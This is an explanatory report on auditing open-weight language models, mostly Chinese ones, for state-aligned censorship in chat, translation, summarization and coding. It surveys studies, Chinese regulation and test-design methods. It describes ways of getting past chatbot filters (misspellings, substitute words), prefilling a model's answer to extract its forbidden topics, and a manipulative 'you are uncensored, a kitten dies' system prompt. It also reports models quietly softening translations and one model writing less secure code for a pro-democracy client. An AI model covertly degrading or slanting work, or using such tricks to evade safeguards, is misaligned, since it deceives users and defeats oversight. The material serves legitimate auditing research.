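# Auditing open-weight language models for state-aligned censorship in translation, summarization and coding

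## What state-aligned censorship is and how it gets into downloadable models

Some language models withhold, alter or degrade their output in a pattern that matches what a state forbids or promotes. This is state-aligned censorship, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, when asked about a banned protest movement, such a model may decline to answer or present the government's account as the only one. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese models, but any state that polices speech and has companies training models could produce models that do the same.

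Many Chinese models are open-weight. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or application programming interface (API), which other software uses to call a hosted model. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), "open-weight" does not imply that the training data, the training code or the filtering of that data meets an open-source standard. Outsiders can inspect the model's weights but often cannot read the text it was trained on.

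People also use these models for many non-chat tasks. In these tasks, the user wants an output such as a translation, summary, label or program, not the model's view.

### Refusals and quiet changes

Hard censorship is a refusal, an error or an empty answer. In one invented example, a model replies that it cannot help when asked to translate a news report on the 1989 Tiananmen killings. In another, it returns nothing when asked to summarize a human rights report on Xinjiang. In a third, it stops writing a script that sorts news articles by topic once the topic list includes Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

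In soft censorship, the model gives an answer but leaves out, softens or reframes the sensitive part. For example, it might translate a full text but change the source's word for "massacre" to "incident". A summary might cover Xinjiang's economy but omit the detentions, and a working script might leave Falun Gong out of a list.

Some evidence suggests that the soft form occurs in real work. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study from the testing company Vals AI, found that during routine tasks some models insert official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model was among them, so the behavior is not confined to models from Chinese developers.

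A program can also become less secure without losing any content. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test in which the company Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different named clients. Almost half of the apps written for a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong exposed every user's private data to anyone with an account, compared with about a third of those written for a neutral client. Hirundo, which publishes a modified version of the model, says it cannot tell whether the gap is deliberate.

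### Filter, post-training and training text

Censorship can come from the service around a model, the training that taught the model how to respond, or the text it learned from.

A service filter is a check on inputs or outputs that the hosting company runs outside the weights. Yu's 2024 comparison, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, describes keyword filters that force the user to restart the conversation when a sensitive word appears. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain prompts brought up a suggestion to change the topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the history. Such filters stay on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

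Post-training is the later stage of training, which teaches a model how to respond and what to refuse. Yu reports that Chinese developers must tune their models toward "core socialist values" to pass registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The effects of this tuning are stored in the weights, so they remain when someone downloads the model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, assumes that the models are released with some political discipline already built in.

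Censorship can also affect a model through its training text. Decades of online censorship have removed much of what Chinese people wrote about protests and other collective action, so a model trained on the Chinese internet has little text on those subjects to learn from. State media remain plentiful. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and says the effects may reach models built outside China, with no sign that Beijing deliberately manipulated those companies' models. Training text can have these effects without anyone instructing a developer, and they also remain in the model after it is downloaded.

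Downloading a model therefore removes the filter but leaves the other two. Telling those two apart takes experiments, and even the filter's effect is hard to determine from a simple comparison. Yu questioned Chinese models both on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and on their Chinese platforms. When asked on Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qianwen defended the right to mock national leaders, but it answered much more guardedly on the Chinese platform. DeepSeek gave pro-government answers in both places, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's description of the Hugging Face versions as uncensored. The test used only seven statements and a few open questions, and some models reversed their answers when asked again, so it shows only that removing the filter does not guarantee an uncensored model.

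### What Chinese law asks of a developer

China's central government regulates generative AI mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Article 17 requires services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. According to the research institute CEIAS, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

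The Measures cover every part of a system where censorship can be applied. Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and correct the model by further training. Article 7 sets rules for training data, but they concern lawful sources and accuracy, not politics. Enforcement has gone further. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped "questionable data sources" and that two other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

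It is unclear whether the Measures bind a developer who only publishes weights, such as a laboratory that uploads a model to Hugging Face and runs no chatbot. Article 2 exempts organizations that research, develop and use generative AI but have not provided generative AI services to the mainland public, and a file of weights is not obviously a service. But Article 22 counts as providers those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means", which could be read broadly. The law firm Covington (2023) noted that the Measures never define "to the public", and that their definition of a provider is broad enough to include developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* asked whether the earlier draft covered an open-source model that is simply available to download,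 a question the final text does not address.

In February 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable for images its users generated of Ultraman, a copyrighted character. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, it mattered that the platform had modified an open-source model, served end users directly and profited from the output. The ruling suggests that someone who only supplies a model has a lighter duty, but it doesn't settle the question. It was a copyright case, and a judge might see political content differently.

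The gap in the law may matter less in practice than it seems, because the big developers, including DeepSeek, offer their models both as hosted services and as downloads. A company that must make a model acceptable for its public chatbot has little reason to train a second, uncensored one to give away. This is an inference from incentives, which no developer has confirmed.

The law was still unsettled in late 2026. China had not enacted a comprehensive AI law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support among Chinese scholars and state media for releasing basic models freely while reviewing or withholding the most capable, but it describes no legislation. Export controls that the government proposed in October 2026 would cover the overseas deployment of models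 containing restricted technology but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Interim Measures, by contrast, clearly cover APIs but may not cover weights. The proposals deal with data, sensitive uses and computing power, according to state media cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). DeepSeek's own risk policy, from December 2026, requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

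### The baseline from chat

The most careful measurement of political censorship in chat is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models, some from 2023 and some from 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Nearly every model answered the whole set in 100 separate conversations, with the order shuffled each time.

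Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable", and measured answer length in characters. They called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. For instance, an answer about the journalist Gao Yu has to mention that the police arrested her. The table gives results for questions in Chinese, and its ranges cover different settings for the randomness of a model's output.

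| Model | Refused (%) | Average length without refusals (characters) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60 | 337 | 8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36 | 386–425 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32 | 244–251 | 18 |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10 | 447 | 9 |
| Llama 2 (US) | 1 | 318 | not assessed |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US) | 3 | 328 | not assessed |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0 | 513–518 | 6–7 |
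| GPT-4 (US) | 2 | 382–390 | 10–11 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0 | 965–998 | 8 |

The refusal gap is large and hard to dispute. The differences in answer length and accuracy are weaker evidence. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even without the refusals, but the supplement by Pan and Xu shows that much of this difference comes from GPT-4o, which writes long answers about everything. Only Ernie Bot's answers were shorter than those of every non-Chinese model, and DeepSeek's were about as long as GPT-4's or longer. On inaccuracy, BaiChuan and ChatGLM fall within the range of the American models, while DeepSeek and Ernie Bot are clearly worse.

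One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and praised the lawful management of a clean online space. The second answer is a clear example of soft censorship, which a count of refusals would miss.

Pan and Xu also asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages for a given model was far smaller than the difference between the Chinese and non-Chinese groups. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, one would expect language to matter more. The paper's figures for length and inaccuracy cover only the Chinese questions. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about the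 charity law or Mao Zedong, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are just less capable or more cautious in general.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that their findings do not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Their study is observational and looks at different models at particular moments, so they cannot rule out that training data and engineering choices contribute. ChatGLM, which came out before the Measures took effect, refused least of the Chinese models, but its academic origins could also explain that. They did not vary the wording of the questions. They also reached the models through APIs, where a service may have been filtering responses, so their percentages may not match the rates for downloaded weights.

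In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI ran the same question set in Chinese on Qwen3.8-27B, a newer downloadable model. A judge model (a language model used for scoring) marked 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) as censored. Interpretic did not name the judge or report any human check, and "censored" may cover more than refusal, so the figure is not directly comparable to DeepSeek's 36%. Ozerov, testing many current models the same month, found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses a lot, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse but often endorse the official position.

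### Why chat results leave other tasks open

A model answering a chat question has to supply the facts, whereas in translation or summarization the user supplies them. A model that never read about the 2011 protests in the village of Wukan cannot say much about them, but it can still translate an article that describes them. Gaps in the training text should therefore do less harm in translation and summarization than in chat, while learned habits of wording could do more.

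Refusals are probably rarer too, since a request to translate a page does not look like a request for a political opinion. The evidence is indirect. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside the software that turns them into coding agents, they typically refused less and repeated official positions less often, but they were still answering political questions, not writing code. Refusals can also have oddly broad triggers. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. A model that refuses such a question might also refuse to translate a guidebook.

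Unnoticed omissions worry an auditor more than false statements do. A person who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist can look him up. But someone who asks for a translation usually cannot read the original, and someone who asks for a summary hopes to avoid reading it, so neither is likely to notice that something is missing.

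## What research on internet censorship teaches an auditor

Researchers have measured secret censorship since long before chatbots existed. They send inputs to a service, observe what disappears, and infer the rules. This is necessary because companies keep their rules secret and no official master list seems to exist. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that the Chinese government holds companies liable for illegal content but leaves them to compile most of their own blocklists. The lists therefore differ between companies and change over time. Some words are sensitive only in combination. A censorship worker cited by Batke and Edelson said that "concentration camp" is harmless on its own but sensitive next to "Xinjiang".

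### How Citizen Lab measured eight search platforms

The most useful study for an auditor to follow is *Missing Links* (2023), from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Knockel, Kato and Dirks tested eight platforms available in China: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing, the social and video sites Weibo, Douyin and Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong.

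Citizen Lab's researchers first had to determine whether an empty results page meant censorship. Weibo displayed a notice when it blocked a search, but other platforms returned nothing, which could also mean that nothing matched. The researchers therefore built queries, which they call truisms, that had to return something unless a filter interfered. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the name Xi Jinping. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result meant the name had triggered a filter. On Baidu Zhidao, they searched for posts that contained "the" but not the name. The filter there reacted to the name even though the query excluded it.

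Some searches were soft-censored, returning results only from state media, government sites or verified accounts. To detect this on Bing and Baidu, the researchers limited the truism to pages on microsoft.com, a popular foreign site unlikely to be on a list of approved sources. If a harmless term returned pages from that site and a sensitive one returned none, the platform was restricting its sources.

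The next step was trigger isolation, shrinking a blocked text until only the words that cause the block remain. The program removes the second half of the text and tests what is left. If the remaining text is still blocked, the program removes more. If the block disappears, it puts some text back. Repeated halving finds the last character of a triggering keyword, and a similar search finds the first. For a text of 64 characters, locating one end takes about six queries. If the keyword doesn't trigger the block by itself, the program searches the remaining text for the other words in the combination.

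Platforms sometimes gave inconsistent results. A harmless truism might return nothing at first and work a moment later, and servers on the same platform seemed to use slightly different blocklists. The program therefore repeated the isolation twice more over about three hours and discarded results that remained inconsistent.

### Names, old blocklists and the news

The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different source of test text.

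In October 2022 they tested the names of 18,863 people with popular Wikipedia articles, a list that did not depend on anyone's idea of who might be sensitive. At least one platform censored 1,054 of the names, or more than 1 in 18. For 449 of these, the researchers saw only soft censorship, so a study that counted only empty pages would have missed over 40% of the censored names. Platforms that could do both rarely used hard censorship. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes a similar pattern across internet censorship, where people notice soft controls less because they resemble ordinary network activity.

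Isolating the trigger also showed that some censorship was accidental. Weibo, for example, restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and people mock Xi Jinping by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh.

In February 2023 the researchers turned to 505,903 keywords from thousands of blocklists previously discovered in other Chinese products. They joined the keywords into one long text and tested as much of it at a time as each platform's query limit allowed. They found 60,774 distinct blocked keywords and combinations. This count excludes Douyin, which kept banning the automated tests.

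The number of rules was a poor measure of how much a platform censors. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for "Xi", while Bing had one, which covered every query containing that character. The researchers therefore estimated each rule's reach by counting the web pages that matched it on the Canadian version of Bing, where they knew of no Chinese political filtering of results. By this measure, Bing censored politics and religion more broadly than Baidu. An auditor choosing a comparison model should therefore not assume that a company's nationality guarantees an uncensored product.

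The third experiment began on 1 January 2023 and was meant to run indefinitely. Every minute, a program collected new articles from 16 news feeds in Mandarin, Cantonese, Tibetan and Uyghur, whose editorial lines ranged from pro-Beijing to strongly critical of Beijing. By 2 April it had found new blocked combinations on seven platforms, from fewer than 200 on some to 4,438 on Sogou. The researchers usually could not tell a new rule from an old one they had just discovered. The exceptions were rules that referred to recent events, such as Weibo's rule for "Chinese spy balloon", after the United States shot one down that February.

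### Where chatbot services block

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues took a similar approach to chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at NDSS, a network security conference, in February 2026. They wrote 80 questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and put each one in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), which made 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent each query five times to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, in a new chat each time.

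A program typed the questions into the website as a person would and saved what appeared on the screen. Meanwhile, the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server. Comparing the two revealed where each block occurred:

- At the input stage, the service rejected the question before searching the web or writing anything.
- At the search stage, it stopped just before or just after sending web results, with no answer begun.
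- At the output stage, it sent part or all of an answer and then hid it.

For example, someone who asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?" could see a content warning on the screen even though the traffic contained a complete answer naming Xi Jinping.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of blocks) |
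| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

The experts chose questions likely to trigger blocking, so these figures are useful for comparing services but not for estimating how often an ordinary user encounters a block.

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same inputs in all five runs. Output blocking was less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its output for a query, only 29 recurred in every run, probably because an input filter receives the same question each time, while an output filter receives a newly written answer. Answers to the question about China's leader were among the most reliably blocked because nearly any correct answer includes Xi's name.

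Trigger isolation worked here too. Ablove and colleagues extracted names and other likely trigger terms from each blocked question and tested them in combination. Every question blocked at the input stage contained at least one combination that triggered the filter on its own. Misspellings or similar-sounding characters then got all of these questions past the filter. For the output filters, the experts guessed which words an answer would contain, and the researchers told the model to write substitutes for them. This also worked for every question, which suggests that these filters mostly check wording rather than meaning.

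The team also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same input blocking in all three. They report no test from mainland China, where the services might behave differently.

The paper's appendix has the most relevant results for someone who plans to download a model, because they concern behavior that can come with the weights, unlike the filters. Sometimes the model itself refused to answer, without any filter intervening. No question drew such a refusal in every run, and those that drew any did so in about three of five runs on average. Qwen also gave conflicting accounts of why China dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang. In one run it called his removal a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

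### Six working rules

These studies suggest six rules for measuring any hidden filter:

1. Pair every test with a harmless control. An empty page means little until a similar harmless query has returned results.
2. Repeat the test, preferably hours apart, because servers can be overloaded or hold different lists.
3. Separate blocking from ordinary failure. After many automated searches, Douyin returned nothing for any query at all, and an unwary researcher could have counted every one as censored.
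4. Shrink a blocked text to its trigger before guessing at a motive. After a public argument between Xi and Canada's prime minister Justin Trudeau, a journalist noticed that Weibo censored the word "potato". "Little potato" is a Chinese nickname for Trudeau, but the real trigger was "pot", slang for marijuana.
5. Refresh the topic list from current news, since old lists miss new rules.
6. Record the date and location. All five chatbot services changed during 2025, so a result without a date is hard to interpret.

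### What changes when the object is a model

A keyword filter applies a fixed rule to a string of characters, so the same input usually gives the same result. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, reacts to the meaning of a whole text, and can change content without deleting anything. All six rules still apply, but each has to be adapted to language models.

Of the methods borrowed from internet censorship research, repeated testing changes the most, because a model can respond differently to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the temperature (how random those choices are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests produced different decisions across the runs, such as a refusal in one and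 compliance in another. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% did, though some of that came from the judge model scoring similar answers differently. The requests concerned crime, copyright and other harms, so the rates for political topics could differ.

One blocked query can reveal a filter's rule, but a model's response to the same prompt can vary, so an auditor should report a refusal rate over many runs. Suppose a model refuses to translate a paragraph about a banned protest in 7 of 20 runs and a matched paragraph about a permitted festival in 1 of 20. The auditor would report refusal rates of 35% and 5%. Citizen Lab discarded inconsistent results, which made sense for a fixed list, but doing so with a model would discard real findings. Qwen gave the official version of Qin Gang's removal in one run of five, and a user who got that run would have had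 no warning.

Controls also change, because an open question to a model usually has many acceptable answers, while a truism has a known correct outcome. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) shows that adapting the older method is promising but difficult. The researchers, two of whom work at Citizen Lab, tested subjects that included 582 keywords from the lab's collection of blocklists and 500 names of Chinese political prisoners, with 491 random nouns as controls. They asked seven American models to "tell me about" each subject, ten times in simplified and ten in traditional characters, and used statistical tests to compare the responses in the two scripts.

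Six of the seven models refused at significantly different rates in simplified and traditional characters when the prompts covered sensitive subjects, but only one did when they used the nouns. However, the models gave more refusals in traditional characters (9,835 against 7,850), mostly because of one Gemini model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if mainland censorship had taught them to refuse. Other measures fit that explanation better, since answers in simplified characters tended to be more neutral. The nouns were also an imperfect control, because the blocklist included 149 sexual terms, which models may refuse for reasons unrelated to China.

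Matching the questions more closely removes some of these doubts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about Tiananmen with questions about Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and questions about Xinjiang with questions about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. A model that avoids all discussion of state violence should treat both questions in a pair alike.

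An auditor can check a translation or summary against its source without first settling the historical facts, because the source fixes much of what a faithful output must contain. Citizen Lab suggested testing chatbots in a similar way, with questions that contain their own answers, such as one that the AI researcher Gary Marcus put to ChatGPT, which declined to predict the religion of the first Jewish president of the United States.

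Censorship becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary failure. A model may refuse a prompt because of its heated language rather than its topic, or leave something out because it translates badly. Varying the tone of the prompt helps with the first problem. Frank found that Chinese models refused even the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions. For the second problem, an auditor needs to compare the output with the model's work on harmless texts of equal difficulty.

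Refusals and distortion can even move in opposite directions. In Frank's tests of Alibaba's Qwen family on 16 Chinese prompts, refusals fell from 25% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, while the average score for pro-government slant rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. The slant scores should be treated with some caution because they come from a single judge model, Google's Gemini. In a related exercise, a human reader agreed with Gemini on only 14 of the 43 answers it marked as politically evasive. Keyword searches and blocking notices are therefore not enough for a model audit, and people need to check a sample of the scores.

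Trigger isolation is less exact when the filter doesn't use a word list. Citizen Lab's program returned four combinations when it tested what seemed to be a machine-learning classifier for pornography on Bing. Most were nonsense, including one that repeated "you" three times before an obscenity, probably because there was no word list to find. Cutting a text in half also changes its meaning, and a model may respond to that change.

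It makes more sense to edit one feature at a time, such as the name, the place or the tone, and measure how much the refusal rate changes. The auditor can then conclude that a certain name makes refusal more likely, not that the name is banned. This takes far more queries, since six edits with 20 runs each would need 120. Language is another feature to test. In Frank's tests, the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions and refused about a fifth of the Chinese ones. *R1dacted* (2025) examines how phrasing and context affect censorship in DeepSeek-R1.

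Topic lists need breadth more than daily updates. A company can add a news event to its filter within hours, but downloaded weights stay the same until someone retrains them. A model cannot have learned a specific rule about an event after its training, although it may treat a new protest like the old ones. The auditor should therefore draw topics mainly from before the end of training and run the list again on each new version. A short list can give misleading results. Frank compared how often Moonshot's Kimi-K2 refused sensitive questions and matched controls, and the gap was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind but 9 points with 32.

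Location doesn't matter when the model runs on the auditor's own computer. The record should instead identify the exact weights and the software that ran them, along with the prompt, language, temperature and random seed. If a hosting company runs the model, the record should also include the date and location, because the company may have added its own filter.

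## Setting up a fair comparison

To distinguish censorship from ordinary failure, an auditor pairs each sensitive item with a control, a harmless text of equal difficulty. The auditor also needs a comparison model of similar ability from another country. Both are best chosen before the auditor sees any output, because the result can depend heavily on them.

### Which copy of the model

One model name can cover several sets of weights. "DeepSeek-R1" may mean DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter model or a distilled version, which is a smaller model trained to imitate it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) both report results for DeepSeek-R1, but those results come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta, retrained on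 DeepSeek's output. The findings may not hold for the full model.

Many people also run quantized copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The search company Perplexity retrained the distilled DeepSeek model to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's model still refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit copy during development but was serving customers the 8-bit one, a problem it had fixed by April 2025. Quantization may usually be harmless, but this one case is a good reason to test the exact file that people will use.

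An audit of downloadable weights should run them on the auditor's own computers. If the auditor has to use a hosted service instead, they should count the service's blocks separately from the model's refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted blocks as refusals, including those by the platform that hosts Alibaba's Qwen. This is reasonable for measuring what users of a service experience, but it would make downloaded weights look more censored than they are.

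The auditor should also give every model the same system prompt, the set of instructions that comes before the user's request. It should be the one planned for the real deployment, or none. Such text can change refusal rates considerably. Yadav and colleagues put a paragraph before each question that told the model it was uncensored and that a kitten would die whenever it refused. Complete refusals fell from 32% to 22% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 39% to 66% for Qwen 2.5 32B, widening the gap between the two models from 7 percentage points to 44.

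Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give nearly the same output each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless people will use the model that way. Suppose a model refuses to translate a paragraph in 40% of runs at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it picks the most likely option at each step, so it may never refuse, and the audit would record 0%. If the refusal rate were 60%, the audit might record 100%. This rounding makes items differ more from one another, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average.

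### Comparison models and matched items

A single comparison model can mislead, because models from the same country differ widely in how often they refuse. Yadav and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B completely refused 63% of their politically sensitive prompts, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 32% and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 37%. The distilled DeepSeek model refused 26%, so someone who compared it only with Llama 3.1 8B would conclude that DeepSeek's training makes a model more open. It is better to use at least three comparison models and report how the result changes when each one is left out.

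Some pairs of models are unusually well matched. The distilled DeepSeek model, for example, started out as Llama 3.3 70B, so the two have the same size and architecture. Rager and colleagues found that the DeepSeek version refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, from Tibet to Covid-19, that the original Llama answered, a difference that size and architecture cannot explain.

The test items need matching too. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organizing a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. One version used Chinese cities, another used cities in a foreign democracy, and the third used invented places. The table shows how often models refused outright in English.

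| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The request was otherwise the same, so a general tendency to refuse political requests can't explain the difference. The invented places also rule out a reaction to place names in general. These results are more relevant than most to non-chat tasks, because the user wants help producing something. But the researchers tested hosted versions of the Chinese models, so they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the weights. The security company CrowdStrike has used a similar design for code, keeping the programming task fixed while changing the political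 details around it.

Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics are a good starting list of topics, but the test texts should not be limited to criticism of the government. They should also cover rallies, petitions and strikes, including ones that officials might welcome. In English, the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60% of those that involved organizing other people. They refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

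### Why language must vary

A model may behave well in one language and badly in another. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 hosted models ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Who governs Taiwan?", in English and in traditional Chinese. To pass, an answer had to engage with the question, acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and avoid Beijing's stock phrases, such as calling Taiwan an "inalienable part" of China. The table shows some of the scores.

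| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2 (China) | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (US) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Testing GPT-4o only in English would have missed its problems. DeepSeek Chat, although a Chinese model, was not worse in Chinese. The data are too limited to support Ko's suspicion that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models to persuade foreigners, because Qwen and Kimi differ by one question and MiniMax leans in the opposite direction.

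Even DeepSeek Chat's gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English. Ko calculates a 4.6% probability that chance alone would produce such a lopsided split, but uses an approximation that works badly for such small numbers. The exact probability is 12.5%, the same as getting the same side four times in four coin tosses. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact calculation whenever fewer than 25 items differ. Ko also writes that 15 of the 17 models varied by language, but the paper's results show 12.

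Who decides what counts as a pass also matters. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring and required agreement with Taiwan's position, so a model could fail by describing the dispute without taking a side. A translation audit can score outputs against the source text, which is a less political standard.

Liu and colleagues found that language can also change the form of censorship. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused less often but deflected more, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

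Each language version should contain the same items. Frank used English prompts in four tones, from neutral to provocative, but Chinese prompts in only the two harshest, so some of the extra refusals in Chinese may come from the tone. Simplified and traditional Chinese also need separate tests where users may write in either script.

### Finding topics automatically

A list of forbidden topics written by experts omits any they didn't think of. Rager and colleagues built a program that elicits forbidden topics from the model itself by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. For instance, the program might start the answer with "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)", and the model then tends to complete the list.

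The program repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a term, starting with the phrase "a sensitive topic", asks the model about it with a prefilled answer, and keeps the first ten terms in the reply.
2. It translates Chinese terms into English and removes any that mean nearly the same as an earlier one.
3. For each new term, it has the model write six requests for assistance and then answer them. If the model declines at least half the time, the program records the term as refused and uses it to find more.

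At the end, another language model groups the refused terms into topics.

To see how much the program misses, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published the 36 topics it learned to refuse. With 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of them according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the program was hardly worth the extra effort on this model.

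The program was much more useful on the distilled DeepSeek model, where it found censorship of Chinese politics that simply asking the model had failed to reveal. The model also skipped its usual written reasoning just before 96% of its refusals. But it did the same before short harmless answers and before long ones that repeated the official position, so a skipped reasoning step is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove censorship.

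An auditor of non-chat tasks can use the program to find topics but shouldn't treat its output as an audit, because it detects only refusals and misses soft censorship. Replacing the six requests in the third step with six short texts to translate would be sensible. Prefilling is easy with downloaded weights, but many hosted services don't allow it.

### Taking the politics out of a prompt

A model may refuse a political request because of the politics or because the request is harmful in some other way. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these two reasons by rewriting prompts, starting with 3,600 politically sensitive ones. Half came from tweets that X, formerly Twitter, had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half came from a public list of questions sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to six countries.

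GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers inserted them into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about…?" If a model refused to answer even this mild question, they counted the refusal as censorship. The percentages below leave out replies that made no sense or only repeated the question.

| Model | Refused original prompt | Refused rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
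| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B (US) | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (France) | 20.5% | 7.0% |

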